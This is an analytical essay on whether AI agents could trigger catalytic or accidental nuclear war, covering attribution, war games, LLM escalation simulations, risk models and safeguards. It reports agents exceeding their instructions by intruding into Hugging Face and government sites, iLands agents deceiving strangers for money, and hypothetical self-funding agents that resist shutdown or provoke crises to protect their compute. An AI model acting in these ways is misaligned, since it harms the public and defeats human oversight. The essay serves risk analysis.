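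After the Cold War, attention turned to terrorists. Hayes quotes the scholar Robert Ayson, who concluded in 2010 that a terrorist attack, especially a nuclear one, could "just possibly" lead to a massive nuclear exchange between states. Terrorists have no cities to lose, so the threat of retaliation that restrained small states works poorly against them.

A paper for an international disarmament commission considered terrorists who used hacking to make nuclear powers blame each other. The paper also argued that outsiders might be able to insert launch orders below the top of the chain of command, according to CircleID's *Nuclear Command and Control Structures Vulnerable to Cyber Terrorism*. Making two governments suspect each other is much easier than forging a launch order, which Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer later judged to be among the less credible dangers.

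In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) argues that AI makes this kind of provocation cheaper and available to more people. Johnson's summary of the article for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes a "double-sided" attack, which hits two rivals and leaves each convinced that the other is responsible. In a crisis, leaders would tend to assume the worst and check less carefully who had attacked them. The instigators Johnson describes are still people who deliberately use AI to cause trouble.

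### Panda's argument

In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) replaces the human instigator with one or more AI agents that pay for their own computing and answer to nobody. Panda says the idea deserves theoretical attention but does not present it as a forecast.

The argument holds only if such agents exist or soon will, they can reach people or systems that matter in a crisis, and a state they harm is liable to blame its rival.

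An agent could help cause a war without wanting one. Panda expects a reasonably well-aligned agent not to seek war, but thinks more ordinary goals, such as getting more computing power or competing with other agents, could have dangerous side effects. An agent might enter a sensitive network for its own reasons, and a frightened government that discovered the agent during a crisis might conclude that an adversary controlled it. In other scenarios, the agent spreads fabricated evidence, sends false messages between governments or pays people to do something provocative.

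Several of these scenarios involve no contact with nuclear systems, so isolating warning and launch networks would not prevent them. Panda also imagines an agent that deliberately provokes a crisis because two nuclear powers are competing to regulate the computing it depends on. This scenario is the most speculative, since the agent would have to value its own survival highly and be willing to endanger a great many people.

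### Agents that pay their own way

Panda takes the term "self-sovereign" from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes four levels of independence. At the first level, a person supplies the agent's accounts and computing and can stop it at any time. An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue at least covers its running costs, but whoever owns the computer it runs on can still disable it. At the third level, it can copy itself to other computers faster than people shut the copies down, and at the fourth it can also change its methods when conditions change.

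Qu and colleagues think the necessary technologies already exist separately and call such agents a near-term possibility. They cite one agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. But they acknowledge that most tests of earning power use isolated tasks, which are much easier than staying in business for months. Websites ban automated accounts, customers' needs change, and people try to trick agents out of their money.

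The best-known recent experiment is iLands, a commercial platform whose AI agents are supposed to pay for themselves. In September 2026, the agents began writing to strangers around the world. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes them as doing useless tasks and then begging for money. According to *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026), some asked for $20 and said they would be shut down without it, and some pretended to be children.

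The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, said in a statement reposted by Smith (2026) that it had more than 27,000 agents and that only 173 had run out of credit. This is weak evidence that the agents could support themselves, because each started with credit worth $3 to $10 and spent about 23 cents a day on average, so it could last two to six weeks without earning anything. The company was also still paying a lot of the computing costs. By 23 October, iLands counted 77,508 active agents, but this figure measures how many agents people had created, not how many could support themselves.

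A few agents do find customers. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes one such sale. The $8 would buy about five weeks of computing at the average rate. A long hacking campaign would cost far more than writing emails, though theft could also bring in far more than essays. EigenCloud, a software company, claims to have gone further than iLands. Its *From wallet to company* says that its cartoonist agent, Sovra, earns and reinvests money without human intervention. EigenCloud has an interest in promoting the idea, and even if Sovra does earn its own money, someone may still be able to switch it off.

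The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not self-sovereign either. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a newsletter essay on the incident, notes that they kept running on OpenAI's computers and did not try to copy themselves elsewhere or buy their own computing, so OpenAI could always have shut them down. Its author nevertheless considers self-sovereign agents inevitable, and has met people, some well funded, who say they intend to release such agents deliberately. It is unclear how many could survive, because competition might push the price of their work down to barely above their running costs.

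No published case has yet reached Qu and colleagues' third or fourth level, so Panda's first premise is unproven. But a crisis over an intrusion blamed on the wrong party requires only that no government ordered the intrusion and that nobody can establish this in time, so the agent need not fund itself. The Hugging Face and Medicare agents already met the first condition, and for a while the second, since OpenAI didn't know what they had done. Self-funding would make the problem last longer, because no company could find the agent in its records and turn it off.

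### Reaching people who matter

The second premise has more support. Agents can reach strangers, and they have entered government websites and a health-statistics portal without being instructed to. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy to emerge in which agents trade with one another and with people faster than humans can directly oversee. An unowned agent that hired someone or bought a service there would not stand out.

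However, reaching somebody is much easier than influencing a nuclear crisis. Most recipients of the iLands emails could tell they came from a machine, and many treated them as spam. An intelligence agency would compare an unknown source's claims with its own satellite images and intercepts. Panda concedes that the scenario in which analysts come to trust a fabricated source depends on how their government uses AI, since equally capable agents on its side might expose the deception.

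Public opinion is an easier route, as Pakistan's defence minister showed when he responded to an invented news story in 2016. But the two countries involved were not in a crisis with each other.

### Working out who did it

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and on whose orders. Investigators usually begin with technical evidence, comparing the intruder's code and methods with those in earlier cases and tracing the computers and accounts involved. They also look at working hours, language, payments and the choice of targets. This evidence may identify a machine or a group of hackers without showing whether a government gave the order. To find that out, intelligence agencies often need intercepted messages or an informant.

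Public accusations have generally taken weeks or months:

| Attack | Accused state | Time until the US government formally blamed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | North Korea | 25 days |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korea | 7 months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia | 7½ months |
| SolarWinds, discovered December 2020 | Russia | 4 months |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Russia | 11 weeks |

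These figures overstate how long governments take to identify an intruder, since officials may wait for allies to agree on a statement or keep quiet to protect a source. American agencies, for example, had already called the SolarWinds campaign "likely Russian in origin" three weeks after its discovery. Attribution in the Sony case was unusually quick, reportedly because the United States had been inside North Korean networks beforehand. Even so, nothing in this record suggests investigators could reliably identify a new intruder within the minutes a missile warning allows.

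Some intruders also leave false trails. Malicious code that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features pointing to North Korean hackers. Security researchers showed within weeks that the features had been planted, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In a fast-moving crisis, the deception would have lasted long enough to matter.

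AI agents weaken several of the usual clues to who is behind an intrusion. An agent can work around the clock and write fluently in many languages, so its working hours and spelling mistakes reveal little about its operator. Many unrelated people may use the same model or tool. Anyone can use the Chinese-made tool Artex, for instance, so its presence in a network is poor evidence that China's government is responsible. If someone steals a model and uses it in an attack, the evidence may lead investigators to the company that built it, and from there to the wrong government.

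If an AI agent acted without a sponsor, investigators would find nobody who had ordered the intrusion. They would also find nobody if a careful government had hidden its role. They might be able to rule out particular suspects, but proving that no one was responsible would be much harder.

Agents also leave evidence. An agent that buys computing has to deal with sellers and payment services, some of which keep records. If investigators can obtain an agent's written reasoning, they may learn more about its aims than a human hacker would have written down. Wijk and colleagues used such records to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, although they needed OpenAI's cooperation. Hyperdimensional proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, linked to a responsible person if there is one. This would help with agents that stray by mistake, but someone who released an agent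 so that it would escape control would have strong reason to leave the identifier off.

### Why a true denial may not help

An innocent government will deny ordering the intrusion, but a guilty one would probably deny it too. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the general reason why talk between rivals settles so little: states know things about themselves that others don't, and they often gain by misrepresenting them.

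A rival's denial can do little to reduce suspicion. In a hypothetical crisis, a government finds an intruder in its warning network and thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival sent it. If an innocent rival would always deny this and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time, a denial should lower the government's estimate only to 79%.

A denial is more credible if it comes with something that a guilty government would be reluctant to give, such as access to its records or help removing the intruder. If 60% of innocent governments would offer such help but only 5% of guilty ones would, an offer should reduce the victim's suspicion from 80% to 25%. But the other 40% of innocent governments would refuse, perhaps because the records contain unrelated secrets, and their refusal would raise the suspicion to about 90%. The victim may also suspect that the help is a trick to learn more about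 its network.

The accused government may not know whether one of its own AI agents was responsible. It would have to ask its intelligence agencies, armed forces and perhaps contractors, any of which might be running an agent that had acted outside its instructions. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A leader might have to retract an immediate denial, but promising to investigate would sound evasive. A channel for reporting AI incidents could deliver the government's response faster but would not make it more believable.

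Evidence that unowned agents exist would help innocent governments by making it more plausible that such an agent carried out the intrusion, but guilty governments could use the same explanation as an excuse. Once a state was caught falsely blaming a rogue agent for its own operation, later claims of this kind would be harder to believe, even when they were true.

### Would leaders act on a wrong guess?

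Panda's third premise is that a state might blame the wrong party and do something dangerous as a result. Examples of wrong guesses are easy to find. In 1998, some American officials thought Iraq was behind intrusions by teenagers, and in 2026 many experts thought a foreign government had attacked Hugging Face. In a crisis, suspecting the rival would often be reasonable, since the rival has the strongest motive to be in the network. But a government that always blamed its rival could be right most of the time and still make a disastrous mistake in the rare case when nobody had sent the intruder.

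Leaders act on the guess less often. So far they have mostly waited for evidence before responding to cyberattacks, and none of the five attacks in the table led to a military response. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but it was already exchanging fire with Hamas and had no doubt about who the hackers were.

Kahn's category also included a war in which leaders did not wait for proof. On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb student killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Friedrich von Wiesner, an official Vienna had sent to study the evidence, reported on 13 July that he had found nothing to show the Serbian government was involved. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum ten days later and declared war on 28 July. Officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped the assassins, but historians still disagree about how much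 their government knew. Many leaders in Vienna already wanted a war with Serbia, so better evidence might not have stopped them. Likewise, the danger of wrongly blaming a government for an intrusion may depend more on how hostile the two governments already are than on how good their investigators are.

Another objection is that people are still more likely to start a crisis. Governments, terrorists and criminals have motives to provoke one, and they can use the same AI tools before any independent agent appears. An agent that needs electricity and data centres also has good reason to avoid a nuclear war, which would destroy both. It is therefore improbable that an agent would deliberately try to start one, but an agent that wanted only a limited crisis could misjudge how far it would escalate, as human leaders have done.

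An accidental intrusion seems more plausible than a deliberate one. Fear of retaliation restrained small nuclear powers in the 1960s, but it cannot restrain an agent that does not recognize its actions as provocative. Companies and intelligence services already have large numbers of agents, and fear of retaliation cannot restrain one that strays into these systems either.

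## How large is the risk, according to war games and probability models?

No known intrusion has led to nuclear use, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. Researchers have instead used war games and probability models. War games put people, or lately AI models, into an imaginary crisis and record what they choose. Probability models break the path to war into steps, estimate the chance of each, and combine them. Both methods give some evidence about how leaders might respond to a warning or a cyber weapon, but very little about an AI agent acting without human orders.

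### A crisis over the Gray Region

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports one of the first large experimental war games on this subject. Over two years, 580 people in 115 teams played it online and at universities, laboratories and military colleges in several countries. About 71% were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16% said they were experts on nuclear weapons.

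Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a country called Our State, which faced an equally strong nuclear neighbour, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed territory, the Gray Region, and declares the territory under its rule. In the second, it invades Our State, readies its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action. Nobody played Other State, so every team faced the same second scenario whatever it had chosen in the first.

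The researchers randomly gave each team one of four starting positions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could get into Other State's NC3 and stop it from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned from intelligence that they were vulnerable to such a weapon held by Other State. Some had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and the rest had neither. The briefing sheets described the weapon and the vulnerability in almost the same words, stating that an attack would probably succeed but that nobody knew how long its effects would last.

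This weapon was probably much more effective than a real one would be. The researchers acknowledge that it would work only against a highly centralised command system with few backups, the kind of system that Schneider later linked with deliberate nuclear attack. They exaggerated the weapon's power on purpose, because if even this version had changed nothing, a weaker one would hardly matter.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Attacked the rival's NC3, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
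|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Just over 30%, together with the row below | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | See above | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% of teams did in the second. None of the teams with only a weakness used them, although they should have been the most likely to if vulnerable states feel pressure to "use it or lose it". Among players on those teams, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some said this was because they doubted their own weapons would work.

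The teams that held the cyber weapon behaved more dangerously. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on NC3. Nineteen combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Many players thought the cyberattack was a mild option because it was covert. In some earlier games, by contrast, players had avoided cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative. Almost a third of the teams that had not received the weapon included it in their plans anyway.

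To make sure they could still retaliate despite this weakness, some teams gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch or planned to automate the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. Under such an order, an intrusion that no government had directed could start a nuclear war without any leader deciding to start one.

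If the four groups were about equal in size, each had at most 29 teams, so 21% is about six teams and 11% about three. A difference of about three teams could easily be due to chance. It is harder to attribute to chance that none of the teams in the other half used nuclear weapons.

The game is better evidence of how a government acts when it holds a cyber weapon than when it has just found an intruder. Vulnerable teams learned about their weakness from a briefing and knew whose weapon it was. None had to explain an unknown program in a warning computer while missiles might be in the air. But if AI agents lead more governments to believe they can disable a rival's NC3, the game suggests that those governments' overconfidence may be more dangerous than their rivals' fear.

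War games that use human players to study AI are at an early stage. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that learning how AI influences "real people making hard decisions" should be a top priority, and that governments and funders should support experimental games for this purpose. It cites an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems. Neither that exercise nor the Gray Region game measured how officers respond to an intrusion by an unowned or straying AI agent.

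### Language models in command

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a simulation at King's College London in which three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for limited use in a theatre of war.

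Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight involved some concession, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear strikes occurred only three times. Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option, and a rule designed to simulate accidents raised it to the maximum.

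The scoring helps explain these results because it gave a model trying to win good reason to escalate. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes against conventional forces also brought an advantage. Deadlines added to the pressure to escalate. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and considers 21 games enough to identify major patterns but not to establish every finding firmly.

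Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use when they asked eight models multiple-choice questions. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers on nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

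Part of the gap between these figures arises because one counts games and the other counts single answers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says Payne's models reached for nuclear weapons "95% of the time", but 95% is the share of games in which this happened at least once. The two sides together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would have included it. The scoring, the deadlines and the models' reactions to each other could account for much of the remaining difference.

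The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed for just 43% of the questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something non-nuclear on others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real national policies, but a score for how "aggressive" a model is means little unless readers know which question was asked.

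Nobody gave either set of tests to human players. The nearest comparison is a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which compared models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive, but Jensen and colleagues note that the game had no nuclear options. People might also escalate more in a format as bare as Payne's. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted war games encourage nuclear use because they hide the ethical consequences of a conflict.

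The larger problem with applying these results to intrusions is that the researchers put the models in command or asked them what a leader should do. An AI agent that strays into a warning network does not choose whether to launch, but the officers who find it or see false information it has produced must decide how to interpret what they see. A model's use of nuclear weapons in a game is poor evidence about whether it would break into a network, and no evidence about how those officers would react.

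The tests are more relevant to AI advisers, since a planner who asked a model for options might receive a nuclear threat on one attempt and a diplomatic proposal on the next. Payne's accident rule also resembles the problem of an unintended intrusion. When chance made a move more escalatory than the one a model had chosen, only that model had the information that it was an accident, and its opponent could not tell whether the escalation was deliberate. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games, but the chosen moves were already nuclear, so there was good reason for alarm even without the accident.

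### A probability model of inadvertent war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the annual chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it mistakenly believed the other had attacked. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power stations. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through the events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen to cause the accident, and adds the frequencies of separate routes that could each cause it alone.

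The main route follows the usual sequence of warning conferences. One sensor falsely indicates an attack, a second kind of sensor seems to confirm it, and staff who are highly confident in the warning bring in the president, who may decide to launch. Barrett and colleagues assume a shorter route during a crisis, when a warning from one sensor may reach the president if staff cannot explain it in time. Another branch covers a terrorist nuclear attack that resembles an attack by the other country.

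Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) and the article give these main inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0% to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Single-sensor alarms | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Alarms apparently confirmed by a second sensor | None or two a year | The same records |
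| Chance that a leader launches on a convincing false alarm in a crisis | Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | No known cases |
| The same chance in calm times | Anything from 0% to 100%, with low values more likely | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |

The risk in this model depends heavily on how long leaders have to decide. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time staff need to explain a false alarm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of about three and a half minutes. If leaders must decide within *w* minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained by then is *e* to the power −*w*/3.5. That chance is about 0.3% with 20 minutes and 75% with one minute, which is more than Russian leaders might have if a missile seemed to come from a submarine near their coast.

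A computer then drew 10,000 combinations of inputs from these ranges and calculated the risk for each. In a preprint of the article, the median result was 0.9% a year, and the middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that no leader would launch on a false alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3% and the middle 90% ran from 0.001% to 5%.

### Why the range is so wide

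Much of the uncertainty comes from how leaders would behave, since very few have had to consider launching on a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues estimate the probability that a leader would launch in that situation. They first treat every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then give less weight to high values for each case in which a leader did not launch. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), which is one half with no cases and one third with one case.

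This method therefore produces a 50% chance of launching in a crisis when it has no data, so the figure is not evidence that leaders would launch half the time. The result depends on which cases are counted. Barrett and colleagues count only warnings that led a leader to consider a nuclear response, so they have a single case. Treating 100 lesser alarms as equally informative would put the chance at about 1%. That gives the safety record too much credit, because officers dismissed most of those alarms before any leader had to decide. But 50% seems too high, because leaders would know that warning systems make mistakes and that a launch would probably bring retaliation. If the true average were 5%, the crisis part of the estimated risk would be ten times lower.

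The absence of a nuclear war so far rules out only high estimates of the annual risk. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one is a good reason to reject an average annual risk above about 8%. Extending the calculation to 2026 lowers that limit only to about 6%. They also compare their results with engineer Martin Hellman's earlier estimate of roughly 1% a year for nuclear war from all causes. The similarity is weak support for their results, because they took their crisis-frequency figures from Hellman.

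*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, as a first step towards better estimates. Recent data on false alarms are harder to find because NORAD seems to have stopped publishing its rates in the mid-1980s.

The 2013 model does not include hackers. Barrett and colleagues assume that false alarms occur at random and that most of the inputs are independent of one another. They warn that this may not hold for terrorists, who might choose to strike during a crisis. The same objection applies to anyone who deliberately spoofs a warning, and partly to AI agents that follow a government's instructions.

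### A worked example with invented numbers

A much simpler calculation shows how far these assumptions can change the result. Let the annual risk be roughly *L* × *C* × *Q* × *R*, where:

- *L* is the number of false warnings that intrusions produce in a year
- *C* is the share of the year that two nuclear powers spend in a crisis
- *Q* is the chance that a false warning passes every check
- *R* is the chance that a leader then launches

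The formula covers only crises, on the assumption that a leader would not launch in a calm period. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is one false warning a year, the powers are in crisis 5% of the time, 1% of warnings pass every check, and a leader who receives one that does launches in 5% of cases. The annual risk of a launch is then 1 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 40,000.

The 1% for *Q* might come from two checks that fail independently and each miss 10% of false warnings. If the checks share software or data, the second might miss half of the false warnings that the first misses, which would raise *Q* to 5%.

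| Invented case | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 1 in 40,000 |
| Twice as many false warnings | 1 in 20,000 |
| Checks that tend to fail together | 1 in 8,000 |
| Every false warning falls in a crisis | 1 in 2,000 |
| Every warning falls in a crisis, and checks tend to fail together | 1 in 400 |

Doubling any of the four factors, including *L*, doubles the risk. *L* counts only false warnings, and most intrusions do not produce any. An agent that steals personnel files or gets into a supplier's email leaves *L* unchanged. If one intrusion in a thousand produced a false warning, the starting case would already involve 1,000 intrusions a year. Intrusions would have to rise to 20,000 a year to increase the risk as much as moving that single warning into a crisis does.

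An intruder who wants to do harm can choose when to act, and one flaw in shared software can defeat two checks at once. Accidental false warnings could also cluster during crises, when they are most dangerous, because governments spy more then, and their defenders search harder for intrusions and may rush repairs.

Multiplying averages can also understate the risk if the false warnings most likely to pass the officers' checks are also the most likely to persuade a leader to launch. Suppose half of all false warnings are crude and would never do either, while the other half pass the checks 2% of the time and then persuade the leader in 10% of cases. The averages are still 1% and 5%, but the true risk is twice what the formula gives.

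The starting numbers are open to dispute. Barrett and colleagues' inputs imply that the United States and Russia spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in crisis, or 0.16% of the time, but their average chance of a launch in a crisis is 50%. Using both figures would cut the risk in the starting case by about two-thirds. *L* is even less certain, since no government has publicly reported a spoofed warning in a military system. If intrusions produced one spoofed warning every hundred years, the risk would fall to 1 in 4 million in the starting case and 1 in 40,000 in the last.

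Over 50 years, an annual risk of 1 in 40,000 adds up to about 1 in 800, and an annual risk of 1 in 400 adds up to 12%.

### What the sceptics assume

AI Frontiers argues that leaders will not let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because elected politicians would not give up the most important decision of their lives and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. It adds that the armed forces have little need for AI here, because most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

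This is a strong argument against the danger that films usually portray, but it assumes that AI needs authority or a leader's trust to affect the decision. An intruder needs neither, and the officers who nearly boarded the Chinese ship had not intended to obey a chatbot.

The same essay is less reassuring about people, warning that AI could make war more likely by intensifying arms races, causing leaders to misjudge one another, and guiding manoeuvrable weapons that leave less time to respond. The essay does not list intrusion into a warning network, but misjudgement and lack of time would make such an intrusion dangerous.

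In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence institute RUSI, the researcher Leo Keay finds "limited insights" about real escalation in the King's College results. Keay has run hundreds of AI simulations of more concrete crises, including one over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional war, and that use usually stayed limited. The crises most often ended in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining.

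Keay says that human exercises led to similar conclusions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulations already drew on lessons from human exercises. The simulations also concern leaders who choose to use nuclear weapons in a war they understand. Even if Keay is right about them, a government that fires because it wrongly believes missiles are on the way is in a different situation.

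### What the worried assume

People who judge the risk serious don't usually expect a machine to order a launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) objects to keeping hundreds of American and Russian weapons ready to launch within minutes based on error-prone sensors, and argues that this has no appreciable security benefit. Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers* describes how a war could begin if one country mistook an exercise, the weather or a malfunction for an attack or a provocation.

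Both warnings assume that a false alarm could survive every check and that a leader might act on it before anyone found the mistake. The first assumption has better evidence, because checks have failed together before, as in the 1961 loss of contact with Thule, while no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. Concern about AI intrusions depends on a third assumption, that agents will reach important systems or the people who interpret their output. This assumption is well supported only for the less isolated networks.

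Sceptics tend to think *R* is close to zero because leaders have strong reasons to wait. People who are more worried think it could be large for a few minutes in a severe crisis, and that the risk from such moments adds up over decades. In the Gray Region game, fear of a cyberattack made players more cautious about nuclear weapons, which supports the sceptics on this point. But some teams protected themselves by giving the launch decision to junior commanders or machines. A launch then no longer needed the leader's approval, so the leader's caution could not be relied on to prevent it.

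## Which measures would reduce the risk, and what has been agreed?

Nuclear-armed states have agreed on very little about AI except that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That agreement would keep an AI system from ordering a launch, but it does not protect the information people use to decide. If a president ordered a launch because an intruder had falsified a warning, a human would still have made the decision. Any measure should therefore be judged by whether it would keep false information from leaders or give them a better chance of recognising it in time.

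### Fail-safe reviews

In the early 1990s the United States held a fail-safe review, an independent search for ways that error or interference could lead to nuclear use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led it. Blair, the former launch officer, later wrote that a Pentagon review in that decade had found that hackers might be able to interfere with a network that carried orders to submarines. The Navy then had to give crews a new way to confirm an order. Congress required another fail-safe review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022, but its findings are secret.

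In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but neither assumption is safe for an AI model. The organisation also wants reviewers to examine more than the command system, because AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which affect how leaders interpret a warning.

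This proposal does well on the test, since it deals with information as well as authority. It is also cheap compared with modernising the command system. The main difficulty is finding people who can do it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who repeatedly said that policymakers don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, and that AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their models would behave there.

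A review also produces only recommendations. An agency may take years to carry them out, as NNSA did, and secrecy usually keeps outsiders from checking. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes that military officials in all nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check their safeguards. Kimball notes that no such mechanism exists yet.

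### Independent checks

Nuclear forces already have safeguards against a corrupted chain of command. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, sorts them into three types and suggests copying them for military AI in general. The first type ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, for instance by checking codes. The second limits how much of the force a single compromised command post can reach. The third checks the order itself, by requiring more than one person to approve it or by letting subordinates refuse an illegal one. Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two types, which protect their control, but to resist the third because it restricts that control.

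The equivalent of a code check for warnings would prove that a message came from the right radar station, but not that the station's computer was reporting what the radar had detected. Catching that kind of error requires a second source that runs different software, or a person at the site whom the warning centre can call, as in 1979. Such duplication is expensive and looks wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong.

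Another proposal is to require a second official, such as the vice president or the defence secretary, to agree to a launch. This could restrain a reckless president. It would do much less to prevent a launch based on a false warning, because both officials would probably be looking at the same data. To guard against that, the second official would need another way to find out what is happening.

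AI tools in nuclear-related systems would need their own tests. The specialists at the Federation's meeting discussed tests that would try to mislead a model and examine how well people and models work together. They also worried about "function creep", in which a tool approved for maintenance gradually takes on a more sensitive job. For example, a model that predicts when a radar part will fail might end up helping to decide which radar readings to ignore.

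### Separating the networks

If nuclear and conventional forces used different networks, a spy interested in conventional operations would have less reason to enter a nuclear system. The United States is partly separating them. Its hardened satellites now carry both nuclear and conventional traffic, and it plans to replace them with one group for nuclear orders and another for conventional forces. In 2025 Boeing won a $2.8 billion contract to start building the nuclear group.

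Separation has drawbacks besides the price. Nuclear and conventional forces would find it harder to share information, which commanders want them to do. By Schneider's reasoning, separation could also invite a deliberate attack unless the government paid for many separate centres. It also wouldn't protect intelligence reports and news, which have to come from outside.

### Proving that software is free of certain faults

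Formal verification can show that a program has a certain property for every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. An engineer writes the property, such as "this program never reads memory it has no right to read", in mathematical language and then proves that the program has it. A second, much simpler program checks every step of the proof.

The method used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small program that controls what a computer's other programs may do, took 20 person-years. Even so, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used seL4 in an uncrewed helicopter in the 2010s. DARPA's testers gave hackers access to one part of the helicopter's computer, but the hackers could not get from there into the flight controls.

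AI may now remove much of the labour of formal verification. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing faults it had found. If that works on military code, it would help with the concern of Gosler, the Sandia engineer, that components have become too complex for anyone to certify. The Federation's report lists searching for software flaws among the lower-risk uses of AI in nuclear systems.

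A proof covers only the property someone specified, and it often comes with conditions. One of Anthropic's proofs applies to test programs that do one thing at a time, on inputs up to a set size. It also assumes that the hardware works as specified, which a counterfeit chip may not. Militaries may have to rewrite old programs before anyone can prove much about them, and a government would need a model it trusts inside its classified networks. Even a flawless program will pass on a forged intelligence report or accept a stolen password. Formal verification would therefore make some intrusions much harder but would not affect others.

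### More time to decide

Extra time to check a warning helps against false information from any source. In Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental war, five more minutes would make an alarm about a quarter as likely to remain unexplained. A forged warning would probably take longer to expose than an accidental one, so five minutes might help less, but they would still help the people checking it.

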